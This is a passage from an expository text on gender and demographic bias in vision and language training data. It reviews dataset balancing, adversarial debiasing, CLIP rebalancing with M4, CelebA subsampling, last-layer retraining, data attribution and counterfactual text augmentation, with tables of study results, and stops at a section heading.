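The model trained on all the COCO photographs had an F1 score of 53.75%, and its attacker guessed gender correctly 70.46% of the time. The correct labels leaked gender 67.72% of the time, but only 60.53% after enough random errors were added to lower their F1 score to 53.75%. The amplification is therefore 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 percentage points.

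To balance the data, the researchers removed photographs until, for every label y,

1/α < men with y / women with y < α

With α = 2, for instance, no object could appear more than twice as often with one gender as with the other. This is easy for imSitu, where each photograph has one activity. In COCO, deleting a photograph of a woman with a fork may also delete a cup and a chair, so the program went through the objects repeatedly until all of them met the limit. It couldn't reach α = 1 exactly, and the set labelled α = 1 has a ratio of up to 1.08.

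| Training set | Photographs | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Leakage expected at equal accuracy | Amplification | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.72% | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 | 53.75% |
| COCO, α = 3 | 17,474 | 62.00% | 67.78% | 57.50% | 10.28 | 52.60% |
| COCO, α = 2 | 15,473 | 56.77% | 64.45% | 54.72% | 9.73 | 51.95% |
| COCO, α = 1 | 6,156 | 53.15% | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 | 42.89% |
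| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.26% | 76.93% | 56.46% | 20.47 | 40.11% |
| imSitu, α = 3 | 21,143 | 68.11% | 75.79% | 55.98% | 19.81 | 37.64% |
| imSitu, α = 2 | 19,149 | 68.15% | 75.46% | 55.74% | 19.72 | 36.41% |
| imSitu, α = 1 | 14,684 | 53.99% | 74.83% | 53.20% | 21.63 | 33.94% |

In the most strictly balanced datasets, the labels contained almost no information about gender. But bias amplification stayed about the same, ending slightly higher in both collections.

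### Children in the kitchen

Wang and colleagues think the models relied on unlabeled things in the photographs. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children often appear in the cooking photographs. If "child" isn't one of the labels, nobody can balance it, and the model may learn to associate children with cooking. Across the whole dataset, children appear more often with women than with men, so the model will then predict cooking more often for women, even though the cooking labels were balanced.

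This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the problem with skin lesions, where networks seemed to use background features that no one had listed. But the experiment shows only that gender information remained, not that children or any other particular feature carried it.

The headline result covers only amplification. Total leakage did fall on COCO, from 70.46% to 63.22%, which removes about a third of the attacker's advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. Amplification stayed constant only because the leakage expected at equal accuracy fell by a similar amount. On imSitu, model leakage hardly moved, so the pessimistic reading fits that dataset better.

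Balance may not have caused the whole improvement on COCO. Balancing removed 73% of the training photographs, and the model became much less accurate. A less accurate model may leak less because its predictions contain less information about the picture. A model trained on 6,156 randomly chosen photographs would have helped to separate the two effects, but the published comparison does not include one.

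The measure of amplification also compares two different kinds of input. The attackers on the models used the raw score for every label, while those on the datasets had only yes-or-no labels. Raw scores contain more detail, such as a slightly raised score for "handbag" that is too low to count as a yes. Some of the measured amplification may therefore come from this difference and not from bias the model added. The difference applies to balanced and unbalanced sets alike, so it doesn't explain why balancing failed to reduce amplification, but it makes the absolute figures harder to interpret.

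### Removing gender during training

Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial debiasing, the method that other researchers used to make skin-lesion classifiers ignore rulers and ink. It worked best on the features in the network's last convolutional layer. The table compares it with cruder methods.

| Method | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
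| None | 9.93 | 53.75% | 20.47 | 40.11% |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81% | 19.78 | 37.29% |
| Whole person covered by a black box | 5.29 | 41.81% | 10.08 | 22.75% |
| Balanced data (α = 1) | 10.37 | 42.89% | 21.63 | 33.94% |
| Adversarial | 4.57 | 52.54% | 6.63 | 37.85% |
| Adversarial, on balanced data | 2.51 | 38.98% | 4.64 | 30.37% |

Adversarial training cut bias amplification by more than half on COCO and by two-thirds on imSitu, but lowered F1 by 1.21 and 2.26 points respectively. No single object or activity accounted for a disproportionate share of the drop. Blacking out faces had almost no effect, which suggests that clothes, posture and surroundings also revealed gender. Covering people completely helped more, but it also hid whatever they were holding. Combining adversarial training with balanced data gave the lowest amplification but greatly reduced accuracy.

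The correction Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017 did not help on this measure. In a model that predicts both gender and objects, amplification was 13.15 points with the correction and 12.85 without it, while adversarial training reduced it to 4.81. A method can therefore make the gender totals look right while leaving the clues to gender in place, much as the first edit of word vectors did.

Adversarial training didn't eliminate gender leakage either. Attackers still guessed gender correctly 64.92% of the time on COCO and 62.65% on imSitu. Leakage also doesn't measure whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men, which is what matters to someone relying on its answers.

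### Gender in the color of a photograph

If unlabeled features defeat balancing, the number of such features matters. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used photographs from COCO and OpenImages, another large collection. They hid different parts of the photographs, much as Bissoto and colleagues had covered up skin lesions, and trained a classifier to guess from what remained whether people had labeled the person in the picture male or female. The table gives some of the AUCs for COCO.

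| What the classifier had to go on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person painted over but the outline visible | 79.6% |
| List of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| White silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Position of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
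| Size, shape and position of a rectangle around the person | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% |

Three numbers describing a photograph's average color predicted whether it showed a man or a woman better than chance. Meister and colleagues think this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while those of women are more often close-ups of people with lighter skin. Women also filled an average of 18% of the picture, compared with 13% for men. Predictions based on ten objects chosen at random from COCO's 80 had an AUC of 58.0%, where 50% is chance.

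Balancing the numbers of women and men gave similar results. The clues also carried over between datasets. A classifier trained on COCO images with a rectangle covering each person scored 60.7% on OpenImages. Collecting photographs from another source might therefore leave many of the same clues in the data.

The team then examined a version of adversarial debiasing from the 2018 study that erases parts of the picture itself. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% were in the background. The method did concentrate on people to some extent, because if a person covers 13% to 18% of the picture, erasing pixels at random would take a larger share from the background. But it still erased about a fifth of the background, which contains many of the objects a model has to recognize.

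Meister and colleagues conclude that removing every trace of gender from image datasets is largely infeasible, because many traces are also useful for the task. They recommend reporting accuracy for each group and using methods that take gender into account, such as separate classifiers for women and men. They also point out that a clue to gender isn't necessarily harmful, and that some differences between pictures of women and men are worth keeping.

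Their conclusion applies most strongly to attempts to remove bias completely. Adversarial training had already shown that bias can be partly reduced with very little loss of accuracy. The conclusion is a more serious problem for balancing, because no one can label every posture, camera distance and shade of grass.

### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

COCO and imSitu are small by current standards. Modern vision-language models learn from billions of pictures and captions collected from the web, with no fixed list of labels. CLIP, an influential example, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together. A user can then sort photographs by comparing them with any phrase, such as "nurse" or "a photo of a CEO". Image generators and chatbots that accept pictures often include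 a model of this kind.

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 150 such models to find out how much balancing helps. Each of the main models trained on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images. The team measured representation bias in the data as the gap between a group's share and a chosen target. They measured association bias as the gap between groups in how often a label, such as an occupation, appears. In the invented photographs of cooks and mechanics, representation bias is zero for a target of 50% women, and association bias is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points.

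Their balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each example a weight q. Let s be 1 if the picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 if a particular occupation appears. The algorithm looks for weights that satisfy

|E[q (s − π)]| ≤ ε_R

|E[q (s − π) y]| ≤ ε_D for every occupation

where E is the average over the dataset and the two ε values are small tolerances. The first line limits representation bias and the second limits association bias.

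With a target of 50%, each woman in the invented photographs counts as +0.5 and each man as −0.5. The sum for the cooks is 70 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 20, so the second condition fails. Reducing the weight of each woman cooking to 3/7 changes the sum to 15 − 15 = 0. Giving each man repairing a car the same weight brings the sum for the mechanics to 0 too, and the weighted totals of women and men stay equal.

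Many sets of weights can satisfy the conditions, so M4 minimizes

½ E[u (q − η)²] + V × (total violation of the limits)

Here η is the share of the data to keep, u is the usefulness of an example, and V sets how strictly to enforce the limits. The first part keeps the weights as even as possible, and the second penalizes any remaining bias. When the limits conflict, the algorithm finds a compromise. It updates its settings after each example, which makes it practical for datasets with billions of examples. The researchers kept each example with a probability equal to its weight, and removed about 10% of the data.

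M4 used gender and occupation labels detected separately in the picture and in the caption, because the two can disagree. In one example, the image classifier labeled the person a woman, while the caption described a male doctor. M4 balanced every combination of labels from the two sources.

### Adding proxies to the balance

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues anticipated that a model might still link pilots with men after balancing, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So they made a second version of the dataset that also removed the correlation between gender and 42 possible proxies suggested by a language model, such as "briefcase", "computer" and "car".

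To measure representation bias in the trained models, the researchers took 8,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the average probabilities the models assigned to the labels "man" and "woman". A model should assign both labels the same probability when a picture gives no evidence of gender. To measure association bias, the researchers used photographs of people and compared how strongly the models linked each occupation with women and with men.

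Balancing gender and occupation reduced both representation bias and association bias. This makes sense because "man" is no longer the safer guess for an unclear picture when the data contains as many women as men, and gender no longer helps to match a picture with the word "nurse" when half the nurses are men. More training on the original data did not reduce representation bias, and it increased association bias, probably because a longer-trained model reproduces its data more faithfully.

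Adding proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with large vectors and long training, but left association bias worse than simple balancing did. The test for representation bias uses pictures of ordinary objects, so it helps if the model no longer associates cars and tools with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think that association bias was worse because the extra conditions competed with the original ones. M4 can't always satisfy all of them together, so improving the balance for briefcases may worsen it for managers. The researchers also note that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can, in theory, strengthen the dependence on gender. The experiments with color and posture show that no list of 42 objects is complete.

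### When to balance

Retraining a large model is expensive, so it would be convenient to train on ordinary data and switch to balanced data at the end. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this by dividing training into two stages, one with balanced data and one without, and varying their lengths.

Representation bias depended on which data came last, even if that stage was only 10% of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, and whether that time came first or last made little difference. A short final stage of balanced data therefore corrects representation bias well but association bias only slightly. This is probably because representation bias is a single general preference for one word over another, which a small adjustment can shift, while association bias consists of many separate links between occupations, objects and gender, and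 training has to weaken each one using the relatively few examples in which it appears. The experiment did not test this explanation. The researchers recommend balancing from the start.

The balanced models could still tell women from men about as well as the others. This is an advantage over erasing gender, since a search for "a mother and her son" should still work.

Balancing also made the models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. The team traced this to the loss of pictures of people, since balancing removed about a quarter of the pictures that an object detector labeled "adult". ImageNet, the classification test, shows few people, whereas about 40% of the pictures in COCO, the matching test, have captions that mention them. Deleting pictures of people at random had the same effect. Keeping the pictures and replacing words such as "female" with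 "person" in the captions largely avoided it.

Filtering out captions that didn't match their pictures also helped. The team trained SigLIP, a newer type of model, on 10 billion examples filtered this way. With balancing, including proxies, its score for finding the right COCO caption rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and its ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%.

Association bias in this model was measured by showing it one random picture of a woman and one of a man, and asking which was, for example, the nurse. The bias is the difference between how often the model chose the woman and how often it chose the man, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

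| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a face dataset, the model trained on unbalanced data assigned the same gender to its most biased occupation about 69% of the time, compared with about 65% for the model trained on balanced data. Most of the bias therefore remained. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough, and should be combined with changes to the training or to the finished model.

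The CLIP study's results agree better with the 2018 results than they first appear to. Wang and colleagues compared their models with a standard that became stricter as the data became more balanced, while the CLIP study compared balanced models with unbalanced ones. By the CLIP study's comparison, balancing reduced gender leakage on COCO too. Balancing also removed far less data in the CLIP study, a tenth compared with three-quarters in the 2018 work.

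### Larger models and measured datasets

Google DeepMind has since used the filtering techniques from *CLIP the Bias* on the training data for a released family of models, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). An earlier SigLIP model had a representation bias of 35.5%, meaning it matched about 85.5% of random pictures more closely to "man" than to "woman". The new model of the same size had a bias of 7.3%. The drop can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the team also changed the training method and added captions in many languages. The filter was also meant to reduce association bias, but the fairness results include no figure for it. In comparisons across household incomes and world regions, the new models did little or no better than the old ones.

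Collecting more data doesn't replace balancing it. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of different training examples from 10 billion to 100 billion while keeping the amount of computation the same. Representation and association bias didn't change, although differences in error rates between groups narrowed. This would be expected if the added images had the same imbalances as the old ones. More examples of a rare group can make the model more accurate for that group without changing which occupations are associated with which groups.

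Larger models don't solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models. The correlation between a model's size and its performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a test of celebrity faces with one known bias, and 0.05 on pictures of cars with several biases at once. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related than model size to accuracy on the worst-performing group. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that better data caused the improvement.

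Until recently, nobody could check how closely a large model's bias follows its data, because web datasets have no gender labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures. The classifiers labeled about 42% of the people as male, 35% as female, and the rest as unclear or mixed. Captions with crime-related words accompanied pictures of men 57% more often than men's share of the data would predict, and pictures of people classified as Middle Eastern 206% more often than their share would predict.

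The team then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client", and compared the share of women in each word's matching training pictures with how strongly CLIP linked the word to women. A straight line through the results accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test pictures, and for about 64% in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the rest to indirect links between words, effects that a straight line can't capture, and amplification by the models.

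This is good evidence that the data matter, and it helps explain why balancing direct links between gender and occupation has an effect. It doesn't mean that balancing would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, a straight line would account for 100% of the variation, but the model would be twice as biased as the data. Only retraining on rebalanced data can show how much bias would disappear, which the team did not do. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant pictures showed people who were not white.

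Because retraining costs so much, most recent work tries to debias finished models. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains an additional network to split CLIP's vectors into thousands of simpler features, then switches off those that respond to nearly all pictures or captions about one group and not to those about others. The paper scores searches for occupations by how far the gender mix of the results is from even, with 0 meaning an even mix. Editing the text vectors of one CLIP model reduced this score from 33.5 to 16.2. A competing method reached 10.2, but it doesn't identify the features responsible for the bias.

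In a larger CLIP model, editing the text vectors reduced the score only from 31.5 to 27.6, while editing the image vectors reduced it to 20.4. The best vectors to edit therefore seem to vary between models. Like balancing, the method needs labeled examples of each group, which it uses to find the right features.

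## Removing examples from a face dataset to break one known stereotype

Balancing had limited success with everyday photographs and captioned web images, where gender is linked to hundreds of objects and occupations. It works much better on a dataset with one strong link that researchers already know about. The standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which nearly all blond people are women. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a classifier trained on CelebA to recognize blond hair correctly classified 94.8% of new photographs but only 41.1% of those showing blond men.

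### From 162,770 photographs to 5,548

The simplest repair is subsampling, which keeps the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random selection from each of the others.

| | Blond women | Blond men | Other women | Other men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 22,880 | 1,387 | 71,629 | 66,874 | 162,770 |
| After subsampling | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 5,548 |
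| Share kept | 6.1% | 100% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.4% |

In the original set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A classifier that called every man "not blond" would be right for 98% of them, but after subsampling it would be right for only half, so gender no longer helps predict hair color. Reweighting achieves the same balance by showing the network each blond man about 52 times as often as each woman without blond hair.

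Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both repairs with GroupDRO, which had also helped skin-lesion classifiers on the trap sets. Worst-group accuracy was 79.7% with standard training, 84.3% with reweighting, 85.6% with subsampling and 86.9% with GroupDRO. The results for the three repairs are within each other's margins of error, and subsampling was by far the fastest.

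The gain from subsampling looks modest here because the baseline is nearly twice the earlier 41.1%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of photographs. This careful tuning probably explains much of the difference between the two baselines, but it depends on knowing which photographs show blond men. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by an average of 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 for subsampling.

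A large network can eventually memorize every training photograph, and reweighting then has little effect because multiplying near-zero errors by a weight barely changes them. GroupDRO has the same problem. In its original tests on CelebA, it scored 41.1% with ordinary settings, no better than standard training, but 88.3% when the researchers stopped training early. Subsampling benefits less from early stopping because it removes the misleading photographs altogether. Without early stopping or similar limits on memorizing, subsampling lost an average of 1.5 points across the four datasets, while reweighting lost 12.

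Discarding so much data can also work poorly. In MultiNLI, a language dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Only about 7% of the examples contain such a word, so most of the data was harmless. GroupDRO scored 78.0% on this dataset, compared with 68.9% for subsampling and 67.6% for standard training.

### Retraining only the last layer

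The last layer of an image classifier computes its answer from a weighted sum of the network's features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on all the CelebA photographs in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small balanced set from the validation data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, about the same as the best methods that retrain the whole network.

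However, average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs, so if they are still the worst group, the new layer misclassifies roughly a dozen more people from other groups for each additional blond man it gets right. This could be worthwhile where misclassifying a rare group does serious harm, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't measure the added errors in other groups.

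The method works because the network had already learned to recognize hair color during ordinary training, but its old last layer gave too much weight to gender. Kirichenko and colleagues found clear evidence that networks can learn the relevant features despite biased training data. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. A standard network scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. Even a network trained only on birds over their usual backgrounds scored 94% on gray.

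This doesn't always happen. The researchers also made pictures with a simple handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the network's features no longer contained enough information for a new last layer to identify the vehicle reliably. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could help the worst-performing group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

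### Finding the photographs that do the damage

Subsampling deletes photographs at random, including many that do no harm. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) tried to remove only the harmful ones. They used data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's answers.

Deleting each photograph in turn and retraining would measure its effect directly but take far too long, so the team trained 100 networks, each on half of the data, and estimated the effects from their gradients. A training photograph gets a positive score for a validation photograph if learning from the first would make the network more confident of the right answer for the second, and a negative score if it would make the network less confident. The scores are designed so that their sum over any training set roughly predicts how confident a network trained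 on that set would be of the right answer.

The program then averages each training photograph's scores over every group of validation photographs, and combines the averages into one number:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

Here τ(g)ᵢ is the average effect of training photograph i on group g, ℓ_g is the original model's error on that group, and both sums cover all the groups. The exponential gives more weight to groups on which the model does worse. Suppose there are two groups, blond men with an error of 1.5 and everyone else with an error of 0.1. The weights are about 4.48 and 1.11. A photograph with an average effect of −2 on blond men and +5 on everyone else gets (4.48 × −2 + 1.11 × 5) / 5.59, or about −0.6. An unweighted average would be +1.5.

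Finally, the team removed every photograph with a negative number and trained a new network on the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on two CelebA tasks, identifying hair color and telling young people from old ones. For the age task, the researchers had arranged the data so that most young people were women and most old people were men.

| Method | Photographs that need gender labels | Hair color | Age |
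|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Attribution, groups found automatically | None | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| Attribution | Validation only | 90.0% | 75.6% |
| New last layer | Validation only | 88.4% | 70.4% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | 88.3% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 74.8% |

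On hair color, attribution is hardly more accurate than simple subsampling. Its main advantages are that it needs far fewer labels and removes less data. In the age task, 40,000 photographs fit the stereotype and 10,000 didn't, so full balancing meant deleting 30,000. Attribution achieved its gains by deleting about 10,000.

Some of that improvement may have come from removing mislabeled photographs. The photographs with the worst scores included many "young" people with "gray" hair, and the team found that many of these had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair labeled gray. Removing the five worst categories of this kind, without any further selection, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Removing labeling errors is useful, but it differs from breaking a link between age and gender in accurate data.

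It also matters that the team trained a new network. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two alternatives to training a new one, both meant to make a trained network forget examples that contained a misleading pattern. One was to continue training without those examples for as long as the original training had lasted. Neither method removed the correlation. Leaving out the bad examples does little to make a network unlearn the pattern, whereas a balanced set penalizes it for relying on the pattern.

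### When nobody has labeled the groups

In the hair task, researchers knew that gender was the problem, they had gender labels, and the dataset contained 1,387 blond men as counterexamples. Many real datasets lack at least one of these advantages.

Jain and colleagues' automatic version guesses the groups instead of using labels. It groups together validation photographs whose classifications depend on different training photographs from the rest. This worked well on CelebA, but for MultiNLI the researchers had to look through the candidate groupings and pick the one that separated sentences with "never" and similar words, which required knowing the bias. They also point out that the general problem has no solution, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the group of examples it gets wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter.

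*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) presents a more recent method that removes 90% of the data without using group labels. It trains one network with extra weight on the examples that are easy for it to classify, so that the network mostly learns the shortcut, such as the background behind a bird. A second network then learns what the first one doesn't capture. The method first keeps examples that the shortcut network got badly wrong, because these are probably counterexamples, and fills the remaining places based on how difficult the others were for the second network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% with all the data to 91.9% with a tenth of it, nearly matching the 92.7% from a random tenth balanced using the true group labels. The method also did well on three other image datasets, but the main tests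 did not include CelebA, and each dataset had one dominant bias.

Other ways of choosing examples are much less reliable. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several on ten datasets. One common score measures how far a network's prediction for a training example is from the label, and the highest-scoring examples are often counterexamples. The table shows worst-group accuracy after keeping 40% of the data. UrbanCars consists of images of city and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to objects typical of either setting.

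| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% | Balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA, hair color | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| UrbanCars, background bias | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
| UrbanCars, background and object bias | 16.8% | 23.2% | 7.2% | 50.4% |

Keeping the hardest examples helped on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but made the hair classifier much worse, while keeping the easiest ones did the opposite. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, because difficulty scores also pick out mislabeled examples. Someone without group labels could not have known whether to keep the hardest or the easiest examples.

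The balanced figure for CelebA is well below the 85.6% that Idrissi and colleagues got from subsampling. The training settings differed, but a set of this size can't be balanced anyway, because it would need more than 16,000 blond men and there are only 1,387. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that balancing group sizes isn't enough. In small balanced sets, choosing the hardest examples within each group did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse.

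### Several biases at once

Counterexamples become scarce when a dataset has several biases. *GRIT* (2025) reports the counts for UrbanCars, where the background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures. Of the 4,000 pictures of each type of car, 3,610 have both matching, 190 have only the background mismatched, 190 have only the object mismatched, and 10 have both mismatched. Removing pictures to balance the backgrounds alone would leave 800 in total, but the objects would still match in 95% of them. Balancing both would leave 80. With a third bias of the same strength, a dataset of this size would have, on average, about one picture in which all three features were mismatched.

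Fixing only one of the biases can make the answers worse for some pictures. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a simple mathematical model in which the car, the background and the object each push the answer one way or the other. Suppose their strengths are 2, 3 and 2. For a city car in the countryside next to a city object, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the answer is right. The object makes up for the misleading background, so if debiasing removes the object's influence, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong.

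In the same model, the worst group never gets worse. When the background and the object are both misleading, removing the object's influence improves the total from −3 to −1. Removing every bias is also unnecessary, because the answer is always right once the car outweighs all the remaining clues combined. Alavi's model describes edits that break a link, such as replacing backgrounds, but balancing is meant to have the same effect. Experiments with image networks showed the predicted pattern, so the worst-group score can rise while new failures appear elsewhere.

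Even the hair-color task may involve more than one bias. *DDB* (2025) notes that long hair may also be correlated with blond hair in CelebA. If blond women have longer hair than other women, a model could still use hair length to predict hair color after the dataset is balanced by gender, much as unlabeled gender cues remained in balanced photographs of everyday scenes. The usual test wouldn't reveal this, because it groups people only by gender and hair color.

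Training data alone can't show which clues to remove, just as the pictures of stars and moons couldn't show whether shape or position mattered. Alavi's proposed system therefore uses the model's mistakes to identify suspected clues, edits the pictures to change those clues, and checks whether the model's answers change. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when it was given a ready-made library of correct edits. When it had to generate the edits itself, it did less well, but still improved on standard training on five of six benchmarks.

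## Rewriting and filtering text for language models

Text is easier to add to a dataset than photographs of faces. A developer balancing photographs can run out of blond men, but changing a word or two can turn a sentence about a female nurse into one about a male nurse. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict words from a huge collection of text. Llama 3, for example, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers can then fine-tune the model on a much smaller collection.

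Researchers have tried to reduce bias in the text at both stages by rewriting or deleting sentences. These changes can weaken stereotypes, but fine-tuning on ordinary text sometimes improves a model's bias scores just as much. Deleting offensive text can also remove harmless writing by and about minorities.

### Good swaps and broken ones

Counterfactual data augmentation works best on sentences where gender is incidental. "The engineer said she would review the code", an example from Görge and colleagues, makes just as much sense with "he". Even a simple swap requires some care because "her" becomes "his" in "her code" but "him" in "I thanked her". Programs can handle this by identifying each word's part of speech before swapping it.

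The method has several versions. Suppose a text has 100 sentences about engineers, 90 with "he" and 10 with "she", and 100 about nurses, 30 with "he" and 70 with "she". Adding a swapped copy of every sentence gives equal numbers of "he" and "she" for each job but doubles the length of the text. Replacing a random half of the sentences with swapped versions balances each job on average and keeps the length the same. One-sided swapping changes only the words for the group that is more common overall, here men. If it changes half of the "he" sentences for each job, the share of women rises from 10% to 55% for engineers and from 70% to 85% for nurses. The gap between the jobs shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30, but the nurse sentences become even more skewed towards women.

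Many real sentences become nonsensical or false when a program swaps their demographic terms. In one example from Görge and colleagues, a program that swaps age terms changed "spoiling our children" in a complaint to "spoiling our midlevels". Another swap changed the Catholic school that dismissed a teacher to a Hindu one, which left the sentence grammatical but false. A report about a billionaire's plan to split California into six states reads just as naturally with "she", but is then false because the billionaire was a man.

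Swapping gender words badly can make a model less fluent. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute this to a mismatch between the swapped sentences and the natural text the model learned from. They swap the gender words first, then ask a larger model to rephrase each sentence with more context. Some of the results are too complex or ambiguous for a small model to learn from. To filter these out, a program collects several rephrasings of each sentence, groups them by meaning, and discards the sentences whose rephrasings are spread most widely across these groups, for example the worst 30%.

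Parihar and colleagues report that this reduced bias more than plain swapping did and preserved the fluency of five small models. They compared it with the original models, plain swapping and several other debiasing methods, but left out an important comparison with fine-tuning on the same news text without any swaps.

### Balancing 50 million tokens

Görge and colleagues combined swapping with filtering in one system, partly because the EU's AI Act requires some developers to look for bias in their data. They tested it on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. It contained 592,243 words for men, such as "he" and "brother", and 235,461 for women. They measured the imbalance as

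imbalance = ½ Σᵢ |cᵢ/C − 1/M|

where cᵢ is the number of words for group i, C is the total for all groups, and M is the number of groups. Men's share of the words was 71.6% and women's 28.4%. Each is 21.6 points away from half, so the score is 0.216. With two groups, it can range from 0, when they appear equally often, to 0.5, when only one appears.

The system first looks for stereotypes. One language model flags sentences that might contain them, and a larger one describes how each flagged sentence is worded, for example whether it makes a claim about a whole group or one person. A formula uses the description to score the strength of the stereotype, and the system deletes sentences that score above a threshold. For gender, it deleted 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences that mentioned women or men.

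The filter makes a fair number of mistakes. Human judges reviewed 150 flagged sentences about age and found a stereotype in about 62% of those that scored above the best threshold. The filter also gave a high score to a sentence that only described a man as a Muslim Somali immigrant, and a higher one to a quotation that criticized racists and sexists.

The system then replaces words that refer to the more common group. A simple version changes each sentence with 50% probability. A more cautious version estimates how many swaps it needs and skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical word, because swaps could make them false. A language model usually chooses the replacement word, and another check rejects results that are ungrammatical or untrue. One person judged 100 decisions from each version, including decisions to leave a sentence unchanged, which counted as correct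 if no change was needed.

| Attribute | Imbalance before | After plain swaps | Plain decisions correct | After cautious swaps | Cautious decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, the cautious version was better in both respects. It changed 80,279 sentences, compared with 189,667 for the plain one. A score of 0.080 corresponds to a split of 58% to 42%. For age and religion, it rejected so many swaps that the imbalance hardly changed. Görge and colleagues explain that English pronouns constantly indicate gender, even when it is irrelevant, whereas writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the subject. The instructions to the language model may not have helped either, since one of their examples of a good swap turns a Buddhist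 monk into a Jewish one.

### What the repaired text did to the models

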